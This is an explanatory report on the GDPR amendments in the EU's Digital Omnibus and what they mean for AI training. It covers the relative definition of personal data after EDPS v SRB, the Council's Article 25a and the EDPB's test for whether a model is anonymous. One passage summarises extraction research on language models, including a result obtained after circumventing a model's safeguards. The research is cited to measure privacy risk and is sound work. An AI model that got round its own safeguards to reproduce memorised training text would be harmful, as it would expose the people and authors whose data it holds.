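# The GDPR amendments in the EU's Digital Omnibus and the use of personal data for AI

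## What the GDPR requires and what the Digital Omnibus would change

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, is the European Union's general law on personal data. It has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds companies, public bodies and associations in every member state, as well as firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to amend it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes "omnibus" as Brussels shorthand for a single legal instrument that changes many others.

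Some of the amendments concern AI directly. The best known would state in the GDPR that a company may, under certain conditions, use personal data to develop and run AI systems without asking the people concerned for consent. In early December 2026 this was still a proposal, and the member states had already agreed on their own version.

### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR applies only to personal data. Article 4, as restated in a Council of the EU drafting paper, defines these as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, and the person the data describe is called the data subject. Names and addresses are personal data. A voice recording or a forum post under a nickname also qualifies if someone could identify the person by means that people are reasonably likely to use. A blog post about its author's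 divorce is still personal data after it is published online, which is important for models trained on web text.

Pseudonymised data can be tied to a person only with additional information that is kept separately. An example is a hospital file with patient numbers instead of names, if another department keeps the list matching numbers to names. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify anyone from them by reasonably likely means, and the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Lawyers disagree about how to treat pseudonymised data when the recipient has no access to the additional information, and the Commission's proposal adopts one side's view.

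Most duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, from collecting and storing it to deleting it. A processor acts on the controller's behalf. When a hospital buys a transcription service, the hospital is the controller and the vendor is its processor. If the vendor then keeps the recordings to train its own product, it has chosen a purpose for the data and becomes a controller too.

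A controller needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6:

- the data subject's consent
- necessity for a contract with that person
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party

AI developers rely mostly on legitimate interest, which does not require consent, because they cannot collect consent from everyone who has written something on the web. The controller must still show that the processing is necessary and that the data subject's interests do not outweigh its own.

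Even when a controller has a legal basis, Article 9 forbids it from processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories cover data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public.

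Article 5 adds principles that apply whatever the legal basis. Purpose limitation means collecting data for specified purposes and not later using the data in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation means processing no more data than the purpose requires. Transparency means telling people what happens to their data, and other articles specifically require controllers to inform people and answer their requests for access. The controller must also be able to prove that it complies.

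National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They investigate complaints, order changes and can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In cross-border cases, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead, which is why the Irish authority handles so many cases about American technology firms. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, issues common guidance and settles disputes between them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Individuals can also sue for compensation. The Court of Justice of the EU makes the final decision on how to interpret the GDPR.

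### Where AI developers meet the GDPR

The GDPR first applies to AI development when a developer collects data. A developer that scrapes web pages, buys a dataset or uses its own users' posts collects facts and opinions about people, most of whom have never dealt with it. It needs a legal basis for this and must inform those people unless an exemption applies, typically because contacting each of them would take a disproportionate effort.

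Training a model on personal data is a further act of processing, and often one that nobody had in mind when the data was created. A company that collected customer messages to answer them must consider whether training a model on them is compatible with that purpose. Data minimisation is hard to reconcile with a technique that tends to work better with more text. Any large web crawl also contains sensitive data, such as people's illnesses and political affiliations, even if the developer does not want it.

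Training produces a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, so the file itself may contain personal data. If it does, storing, selling or publishing it is processing under the GDPR, and people may have rights against whoever holds it. Otherwise, the GDPR restricts the holder much less, even if the training set contained many names.

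When people use the model, they enter information about themselves and others, and its answers may contain true or false statements about named individuals. A lender that lets a model reject applicants is also subject to Article 22, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A provider that keeps users' conversations for the next round of training is collecting training data again, and this data is much more intimate than what it collected before.

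### The package of November 2025

The package contained two proposed regulations. The narrower one, COM(2025) 836, known as the AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The broader one, COM(2025) 837, known as the Data Omnibus, contains all the GDPR amendments.

The GDPR amendments are only part of the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also change the parallel data protection rules for EU institutions, the ePrivacy Directive (the source of the cookie rules) and several laws on reporting cybersecurity incidents. It would merge three older laws on sharing and re-using data into the Data Act, which already governs access to data from connected products, among other things. It would also repeal most of a 2019 regulation on how online platforms deal with business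 users. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the EU would then have two main data laws, the Data Act and the GDPR.

The stated aim is to simplify the rules to make the EU more competitive. In the memorandum attached to its proposal, the Commission cites a September 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, for the view that the accumulation of rules has sometimes harmed competitiveness. According to Rijo, the Commission had by February 2025 set a target of cutting reporting burdens by at least a quarter. In October 2025, the heads of state and government asked for proposals to simplify digital law in particular. A four-week call for evidence closed on 14 October 2025 with 513 responses, and the Commission published its proposal five weeks later.

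In the memorandum, the European Commission calls the amendments "technical in their nature" and maintains that they preserve the existing standard of protection. It reports that stakeholders in its consultations generally found the GDPR balanced and still fit for purpose. Complaints came especially from smaller companies and associations whose processing is limited and often low-risk, and many stakeholders wanted clarity about the existing rules more than new ones. These responses are decent evidence for lighter paperwork and better guidance, but weaker evidence for special provisions on AI training, which few small associations undertake. For those provisions, the Commission argues separately that data are a "fundamental resource" for the economy and that clear rules on training would give businesses and investors legal certainty.

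The amendments may not be merely "technical". In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an article-by-article review of the proposal, the law firm Kennedys accepts that the amendments are not presented as reopening the GDPR's core principles. But it finds that several would materially change how obligations work in practice, and singles out breach reporting and the boundary with the cookie rules.

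### How the two proposals become law

Both proposals follow the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. After the Commission publishes a draft, the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 governments, and the European Parliament each work out a position. In the Council, national officials, chaired by the country that holds the six-month presidency, go through the text until the member states' ambassadors agree on a negotiating mandate. In Parliament, the responsible committees publish a draft report, and members propose amendments and vote. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in a trilogue to settle a final text. Parliament and the Council must both formally adopt that text before it can be published in the EU's Official Journal and take effect.

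The AI Omnibus has already completed the legislative process. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, and the ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rijo dates the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 to 8 July and its publication to 24 July. The regulation mainly postpones the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems.

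The Data Omnibus has moved more slowly. The ambassadors considered a compromise on 7 October 2026 but agreed a mandate only on 21 October, after further talks had strengthened the protection of trade secrets. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the result, Council document 14756/26, as a 179-page text. The Irish foreign minister, Helen McEntee, whose government held the presidency, promised simpler rules and "high standards for data privacy", according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The title of Rudl (2026), *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), gives the opposite reading.

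Trilogue cannot begin until Parliament has a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026, summarised in MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the camps were still far apart in early October. Parliament's position is likely to come in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), which cites the German news site netzpolitik.org.

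The Digital Omnibus was still pending on 19 November 2026, exactly a year after it was proposed. That day, a broad coalition urged EU lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights in the name of simplification. The French human rights league (LDH) published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

Under the Commission's proposed timetable, the regulation would enter into force three days after publication, and much of it would apply immediately. Incident reporting through a new EU portal would start 18 months later, or 24 months later if the portal is not ready.

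### The joint opinion of the data protection authorities

The EDPB and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the Data Omnibus on 11 February 2026, according to a draft mandate of the Council of the EU, and it comes up in almost every argument about the amendments. The opinion is advisory, so neither Parliament nor the governments have to follow it, but it carries weight because the two bodies will have to apply whatever text emerges. They also have a stake in the outcome. The Commission's draft would let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal data, with the EDPB giving an opinion within eight weeks. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that EDPB guidance should set those criteria instead.

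In an explanatory note of April 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU wrote that it had considered the opinion further, on the recommendation of several delegations, in preparing its second compromise text. It is harder to tell how much the opinion changed governments' views. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the opinion supported the governments' resistance to a new definition of personal data, but traces that resistance back to February 2026, the month the opinion appeared.

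### The GDPR amendments

Article 3 of the Data Omnibus contains the changes to the GDPR. The first group covers research, individual rights, automated decisions and impact assessments, which are the written risk analyses that controllers must carry out before high-risk processing. Kennedys and the European Commission's memorandum describe the Commission's text on these points.

| GDPR article | Subject | Law today | Commission text |
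|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5(1)(b) | Scientific research | Re-use for research counts as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards | Defines scientific research and clarifies that re-use for it is compatible |
| 12 | Access requests | Controllers may refuse or charge for manifestly unfounded or excessive requests | Extends this to abusive requests made for aims unrelated to data protection |
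| 13 | Information duties | No duty where the person already has the information | Lighter duty where the person can be expected to have it and high risk is unlikely; new exemption for research |
| 22 | Automated decisions | Allowed where necessary for a contract, among other exceptions | Contract exception applies even if a human could take the decision |
| 35 | Impact assessments | National lists of processing that requires one | EU-wide lists and a common template |

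The governments' position on the other amendments is clearer, and in places they refuse outright. Accounts differ on the most important amendment, which concerns the definition of personal data. Rijo writes that the mandate contains a "relative" definition, under which the same file can be personal data for one holder but not for another. White and The Brussels Times report that the Council keeps the current definition. These accounts can both be right, because the Court of Justice already reads the current definition as partly relative, and keeping the wording preserves that reading.

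William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) compares the texts and shows that the Commission's proposed Article 88c, on AI, has no equivalent in the current GDPR. The Council keeps the idea but renumbers the article as 88bis.

| GDPR article | Subject | Commission text | Council text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(1), new 41a | Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for an entity that cannot reasonably identify the person; Commission sets criteria for pseudonymised data | Keeps the current definition; adds an article on pseudonymisation |
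| 9 | Special categories | New exceptions for residual sensitive data in AI and for biometric checks under the user's sole control | Allows sensitive data in AI training and biometric verification, with new safeguards |
| 33, new 33a | Data breaches | Controllers report only high-risk breaches, within 96 hours instead of 72, through one EU portal | National portals in place of the EU portal |
| New 88a | Cookies | Moves the rules into the GDPR where personal data are involved; six-month wait before asking again after a refusal | Deletes the article; amends the ePrivacy Directive instead, with six consent-free purposes and a four-month wait |
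| New 88b | Browser signals | Websites must honour machine-readable privacy choices | Deletes the article |
| New 88c (Council: 88bis) | AI development and operation | Confirms that legitimate interest can serve as the legal basis | Keeps this, with clarifications on the legal basis and safeguards |

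## When data, or a trained model, counts as personal data

Much AI training data is close to the boundary between personal and anonymous data, because hospitals, banks and app makers often replace names with codes before sharing a file. The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that such a file might not be personal data for the company that receives it. EU governments first deleted this, then in October 2026 restored part of it in a different article.

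### Identifiable by whom

Article 4(1) covers information that relates to an identifiable person, and recital 26 explains how to judge whether someone is identifiable. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before an EU law's articles, and courts use them to interpret the articles.) One must consider all the means of identification reasonably likely to be used, "either by the controller or by another person", and objective factors such as cost, time and available technology.

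The words "another person" can be read in two ways. Under the absolute reading, a file is personal data for everyone who holds it if anybody could reasonably identify the people in it. Under the relative reading, the file's status is assessed separately for each holder. A coded patient file can then be personal data for the hospital that keeps the list of names and anonymous for a laboratory that cannot get the list. The absolute reading is simple and hard to evade, but it gives the laboratory duties towards people it could never find. The relative reading avoids this but requires a separate and sometimes difficult assessment for every recipient.

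On either reading, a person can be identified without anyone learning their name. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, an advertising company receives browsing histories from several websites, each attached to a code derived from the visitor's device. The company never learns who the visitors are, but it recognises them from site to site and chooses adverts for them, so the EDPB considers them identifiable. A developer that trains a recommendation model on coded user histories, and then uses the model on the same users, is in much the same position.

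### From *Breyer* to *EDPS v SRB*

In *Breyer v Germany* (C-582/14), decided in 2016, the Court of Justice considered whether dynamic IP addresses were personal data for a website operator. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, had objected to federal websites storing their visitors' addresses. Dynamic addresses change from one connection to the next, and only the visitor's internet provider could match one to a customer. The Court held that the addresses could still be personal data for the operator if it had a reasonably likely way of obtaining the identifying information from the provider. German law appeared to let the operator do this after a cyberattack, for instance, by going to the authorities, who could get the customer's name from the provider. If so, the addresses were personal data for the operator. The Court added that a means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would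 take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

Both sides could cite *Breyer*. The court reached a broad result by treating an IP address as personal data even though its holder did not know the user's name. But its reasoning depended on whether that particular holder could identify the user, as the relative reading requires.

The leading judgment is now *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it put Banco Popular Español under resolution, and the bank's shareholders and some of its creditors lost their investments. The SRB later had to decide whether to compensate them and invited them to comment. They registered with proof of identity and ownership,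 then answered seven questions in an online form.

The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, and its software identified 20,101 of the comments as identical. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and the staff who read the comments could not see who had written them. In June 2019 the SRB passed 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which had earlier assessed whether the investors would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. Deloitte saw the codes but never had access to the registration data, and only the SRB could link the codes to that data.

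Some of the investors complained to the EDPS that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, finding that the comments were pseudonymised personal data and that the SRB should have told people Deloitte was a recipient. The SRB challenged the decision in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, which annulled it in April 2023 because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The EDPS appealed with the EDPB's support. The Commission intervened on the SRB's side, two years before it proposed to amend the definition of personal data.

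The case arose under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court of Justice held that the regulation's definition of personal data must be interpreted in the same way as the GDPR's.

The first question was whether the comments "related" to their authors. The General Court had wanted the EDPS to analyse the content, purpose and effect of each opinion. The Court of Justice found this unnecessary, because a personal opinion expresses someone's thinking and is therefore closely linked to that person. This holding is strict for AI developers, because it means that every product review and forum post in a training set relates to its author, whatever its subject. Whether the text is personal data then depends only on whether its author is identifiable.

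On identifiability, the EDPS had argued that pseudonymised data are always personal data because a key exists. The judges rejected this. They reasoned that pseudonymisation is a set of technical and organisational measures that reduce the risk of someone linking data to a person, and is not part of the definition of personal data. Because a key exists, such data cannot be anonymous for everyone. But if the measures really prevent a given holder from making the link, they can affect whether the data are personal for that holder.

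The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if two conditions were met. Deloitte had to be unable to lift the measures while the comments were under its control, and the measures had to prevent it from identifying the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The second condition might well not be met for an investor who mentioned a lawsuit or an unusually large shareholding.

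The Court also considered cases where a recipient passes data on, drawing on an earlier judgment about vehicle identification numbers, *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (C-319/22). Such a number is not personal data for someone who cannot look up the vehicle's owner. It becomes personal data for a repair shop that can, and indirectly also for the manufacturer that makes the number available to the shop. The EDPB reads the two judgments together to mean that data are personal for the purposes of a transfer if the transfer is reasonably likely and one cannot rule out that the receiver has the means to identify people.

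According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data must be assessed from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the investors when it collected their comments, so its privacy statement had to name Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

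The EDPS therefore won the appeal, but the Court rejected its general argument. In its oral pleading (EDPS, 2025), it had called the controller's perspective the primary one and the separation of perspectives "wholly artificial". The Court accepted the controller's perspective for the duty to inform but otherwise separated the perspectives. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) describes the outcome as its title suggests. Some lawyers went further. *CJEU Clarifies Concepts of Personal and Pseudonomysed Data* (Van Overstraeten, Fraeyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the Court found the comments not to be personal data for Deloitte. The Court wrote only that the measures "may" have that effect, and it left others to check whether the two conditions were met.

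### The Commission's definition

Two months after the judgment, the Commission proposed to add three sentences to Article 4(1). The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces them in the course of deleting them. In substance:

- Information is not personal data for everyone merely because one entity can identify the person.
- It is not personal data for an entity that cannot identify the person by means which that entity is reasonably likely to use.
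- It does not become personal data for that entity merely because a "potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person.

The Commission presented the change as a way of taking the ruling into account, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The first sentence of the change follows the ruling closely, but the second is broader than what the Court decided. The Court was addressing pseudonymised data protected by measures that had to work in practice. The Commission's second sentence would apply to any information, including IP addresses and advertising codes, and mentions no such measures.

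The third sentence is the hardest to reconcile with the case law. The Commission wrote in an accompanying recital that passing information to someone who can identify the person makes it personal data "only for those third parties". In *Scania*, the Court of Justice had held that the information also becomes personal data, indirectly, for the supplier. Under the Commission's wording, a company that cannot identify anyone could have sold a dataset to buyers who can, without having to justify the sale under the GDPR. The buyers would have had to comply with the GDPR once they received the data.

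A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria for pseudonymised data. This would have given companies a single standard, which is very useful to a small developer without a privacy department. But a political body would have written the criteria, which would in effect have set the limits of the independent authorities' jurisdiction.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both provisions in their joint opinion. The National Law Review reports that the two bodies largely endorsed the package but showed "marked unease" about redefining personal data. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* suggests that the July 2026 guidelines treat the question at such length partly because the EDPB opposed settling it through legislation. The EDPB accepts that data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, and devotes much of its draft to the consequences.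 But it disagrees with the Commission about the limits on that principle and who sets them.

### From deletion to Article 25a

The Council's draft of 20 February 2026 deleted the three sentences and Article 41a. It replaced them with only a recital asking the EDPB for guidelines on how to pseudonymise data effectively and when pseudonymised data may stop being personal data for certain entities. Controllers would have remained responsible for that judgement. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* described the deleted provisions as the Commission's two main amendments and concluded that the governments were burying the Commission's attempt to reopen the GDPR.

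In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the removal of both provisions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, it took the removal as evidence that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and the data protection authorities.

Several governments still wanted the articles to address pseudonymisation, because a recital cannot create a rule on its own. In April the presidency offered them a new Article 29a, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The article's first paragraph would have moved parts of recitals 26 and 28 into the binding text, including the test of reasonably likely means. Two further paragraphs would have required the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents people other than the controller from identifying anyone. The presidency preferred an opinion to guidelines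 because opinions are part of the GDPR's consistency mechanism, through which the authorities settle common positions. Such an opinion does not bind companies or national authorities, but it can lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

Article 29a would have kept to the ruling in *EDPS v SRB* and left regulators to spell out the details. Some supporters of reform disliked this. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was trimming the law, lengthening the recitals and giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. The criticism has some force, because the EDPB had supported the losing argument about pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB* and would have been asked to explain what the judgment means. However, the EDPB's draft guidelines, which appeared a month later,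 did adopt the relative reading.

The October mandate leaves Article 4(1) unchanged and adds a new Article 25a, which Cornelißen summarises in four rules. Pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that third party passes the data to someone who can identify them, this again counts as processing personal data. Anyone who processes the data on a controller's behalf always remains under the GDPR. The EDPB is to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation must look like in practice.

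### How Article 25a compares with the judgment

Most of Article 25a restates *EDPS v SRB*, but unevenly. The rule for third parties matches what the Court held about Deloitte, provided that "cannot identify" includes the Court's two conditions. If companies could satisfy Article 25a just by showing that they never received the key, the article would go beyond the judgment, because a detailed record can identify a person without any key. The test of reasonably likely means in the unchanged definition counts against that reading.

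The rule on processors goes further than anything the Court had to decide. The judges referred to processing under Deloitte's control and did not discuss whether Deloitte was acting on the SRB's behalf. Under the EDPB's guidelines, anyone who processes data on behalf of a controller must treat them as the controller would. Otherwise a company could escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work to a contractor without the key. Article 25a would make this law. It would cover a common arrangement in AI, in which a cloud provider or specialist firm follows a client's instructions to train a model on the client's coded data.

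The mandate rejects the Commission's third sentence, on passing data on, and returns to the approach in *Scania*. Article 25a may still be looser than the judgments, as the EDPB reads them, about when the GDPR starts to apply. The EDPB would have a company consider likely transfers as soon as it receives the data, so a developer that planned from the start to share a dataset with a partner able to identify people would hold personal data from the first day. In Cornelißen's summary, Article 25a applies when the third party actually passes the data on. If the final text works that way, the developer could keep the data and train on them outside the GDPR, which would apply only to the transfer.

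Article 25a is also narrower than the Commission's proposal, because it concerns only pseudonymised data. For an IP address or a device code that nobody has pseudonymised, companies would still rely on *Breyer* and the cases after it.

Defenders of the relative reading argue that it also benefits the people in the data. *Context Is Not a Loophole* calls this reading an application of recital 26 rather than "a gift to industry". If a company gains nothing by making data anonymous for a recipient, the argument goes, it will keep sharing personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements. This is plausible for a hospital choosing between a coded file and a file with names. It is less persuasive for a data broker, whose product is valuable because buyers can recognise people in it. In such cases, the rule on passing data on provides most of the protection. A companion essay, *Anonymisation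 After SRB*, welcomes the EDPB's acceptance of context but considers its framework too burdensome to count as simplification.

That burden is real. Under the draft guidelines, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, a company can test a dataset against three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect the records to information about the same person elsewhere.
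- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

A dataset that meets all three criteria is anonymous. One that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but needs further analysis. The company can assess the data separately for each recipient, or ignore the differences between recipients and accept that it will sometimes treat anonymous data as personal. Patient records will often fail the first criterion, because the more details a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique.

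### A hospital, a developer and an insurer

The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records to an independent research institute. Extending that example shows how the texts differ. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with random codes, keeps the key and gives the records to an AI developer. The developer wants to train a diagnostic model for its own product, so it is not the hospital's processor. It cannot identify the patients. Some months later, it passes the records to a partner insurer, which can match many of them to names because it knows when and where its customers received treatment.

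| Text | Hospital | Developer, while holding the records | Transfer to the insurer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR today, as the EDPB reads the case law | Personal data | Not personal, unless such a transfer is already reasonably likely | Processing of personal data | Personal data |
| Commission | Personal data | Not personal | Outside the GDPR for the developer | Personal data |
| Council, February and April drafts | As today | As today, with EDPB guidance | As today | As today |
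| Council, Article 25a | Personal data | Not personal | Processing of personal data | Personal data |

Because the hospital holds the key, it always needs a legal basis and an exception to the ban on processing health data before it shares the data. When it collects data from patients, it must also tell them about recipients such as the developer, even if the developer will not be able to identify the patients.

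The texts differ over the transfer to the insurer. Under the current law and Article 25a, the developer would need its own legal basis and its own exception for health data, which it would struggle to find for a sale to an insurer. Under the Commission's text it would need neither. The insurer would be breaking the law if it had no justification for using the records, but a patient would first have to find out, and the developer would have no duty under the GDPR to tell anyone.

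The result would change if the developer trained the model for the hospital and on its instructions, because the developer would then be a processor. Under both the EDPB's guidelines and Article 25a, the records would be personal data in its hands, even though it still could not identify a single patient. The Commission's wording has no exception for processors, so a contractor without the key might have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it.

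The other change is a ban on re-identification. The Commission's recital points to the European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law on sharing health records, which forbids users of those records to re-identify patients. If a law of this kind bound the insurer, matching the records to names would normally no longer count as a reasonably likely means of identifying patients. The EDPB accepts this as a starting point but would let evidence rebut it, for example if nobody enforces the ban or if others have broken it in similar cases. The EDPB would count a ban in the contract between the developer and the insurer only as a supplement to technical measures, since the parties can change or ignore it.

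### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The developer in this example has both the records and a model it has trained on them, and it might delete the records and publish the model. Neither the Commission's new definition nor the Council of the EU's articles on pseudonymisation mention models. But according to recitals in the Council's February draft, an AI model may in some instances retain personal data, including sensitive data. The proposed rules on removing such data would have no purpose if models could not contain it.

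In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, the EDPB concluded that not all models trained on personal data are anonymous. A model qualifies as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide information about the people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot qualify.

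Authorities are to apply this test case by case and look at the developer's evidence on points such as how it chose and filtered its training data, whether it used techniques that limit the influence of any single record, and how the model withstood known attacks. These attacks include attempts to establish whether a given person's data were in the training set (membership inference) and attempts to make the model reproduce training text. A developer with no documentation will find it hard to show that its model is anonymous. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of EDRi warned that so much discretion for national authorities could lead to inconsistent enforcement (Euronews, 2024).

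National authorities had already disagreed about the principle. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a discussion paper arguing that large language models do not store personal data. Such a model breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and training adjusts numerical weights that express how tokens relate to each other. Nothing in the resulting file corresponds to a person the way a customer number or an IP address does. The authority knew that researchers had recovered training text from models, but doubted that such attacks were a reasonably likely means of identification. On this view, people can demand to see or correct the answers a system gives about them, but they have no rights over the model itself. The developer must still follow the GDPR when training a model.

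The Hamburg paper describes the file accurately, but its legal conclusion is weaker because the definition of personal data does not depend on storage format. A compressed archive contains no readable names either, yet it can hold personal data because anyone can unpack it. Whether a model contains personal data depends on how easily someone can extract a person's data from the weights, which researchers can measure.

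A model may complete a sentence about John Smith correctly because its training text contained that sentence, or because the answer is easy to guess. Measuring memorisation requires distinguishing the two. The EDPB faces the same difficulty with anonymised datasets and proposes a comparison. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* the same data without Smith's records, and *A* the process that turns data into a supposedly anonymous result. If one can infer the same thing about Smith from *A(D′)* as from *A(D)*, the inference comes from general knowledge about the population. If one can infer it only from *A(D)*, the inference depends on his records, and the result relates to him. The guidelines do not limit *A* to any one technique, so one can read it as the training of a model.

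Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues made a similar distinction in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained hundreds of small language models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, some on random strings of bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model must have memorised anything it can predict about them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When models were trained on real text, their memorisation of individual passages rose until they reached this capacity, then declined as they learned general patterns instead.

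This capacity is small compared with the data that developers use. If the rate also holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, the smallest of which is that size, on about 15 trillion tokens. The smallest model would therefore have an average capacity of about 0.002 bits per token, so it could contain only a tiny fraction of its training text. The finding supports Hamburg's intuition for the typical sentence about a typical person.

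Averages can hide large differences between books, however. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues cut books into passages of 100 tokens. They gave a model the first half of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half word for word. The larger models had not memorised most of the books tested. But Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had memorised about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time.

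In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang then tested commercial systems, where users see only the answers and the company can filter them. They gave each system the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. For the same novel, they recovered 76.8 per cent of the text, nearly word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3. They recovered 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after circumventing its safeguards, but only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. All four models are now old. The differences between their results suggest that a developer's safeguards strongly affect the likelihood of obtaining data through queries, which is the second half of the EDPB's test.

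Famous novels are an extreme case because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web, whereas a private person's address may appear only once. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues still recovered names, telephone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some text that occurred in only one training document. So a developer cannot infer from a low average rate of extraction that its model is anonymous, because the EDPB's test concerns the people whose data someone can extract, however few they are.

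Memorisation is a greater concern for the hospital's developer than for the developer of a general chatbot. A few thousand patient records take up far less than the capacity of even a modest model, and repeated training on a small dataset encourages memorisation. The developer would need to try to extract records from the model before claiming that the model contained none.

Opinion 28/2024 came nine months before *EDPS v SRB*, and the relative reading adds a complication. Suppose the model can reproduce coded patient records. The developer cannot identify the patients from them, but the insurer can, if it obtains the model and prompts it with dates of treatment. Under the Commission's definition, the developer could argue that the GDPR did not apply to publishing the model. Article 25a would lead to the opposite result if publishing a model counts as passing on the pseudonymised data in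 it. The Council's text, as Cornelißen summarises it, leaves that question open. The complication largely disappears for names and addresses from the open web, because they identify people to anyone who extracts them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try the published extraction methods or hire someone who knows how to use them.

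## How developers justify training on personal data today

Developers that train models on text from the web almost always rely on legitimate interest, the legal basis in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The GDPR does not mention AI, so they have to work from its general wording, regulators' guidance and a few court decisions.

### Why developers rarely ask for consent

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Developers that collect web pages usually cannot ask for consent because they do not know who wrote most of the pages or how to reach the writers. Consent for older posts is even harder to get, since someone who posted in 2009 may have abandoned both the account and the email address. Posts also describe other people, and someone who consents to the use of his complaint about a neighbour cannot consent for the neighbour.

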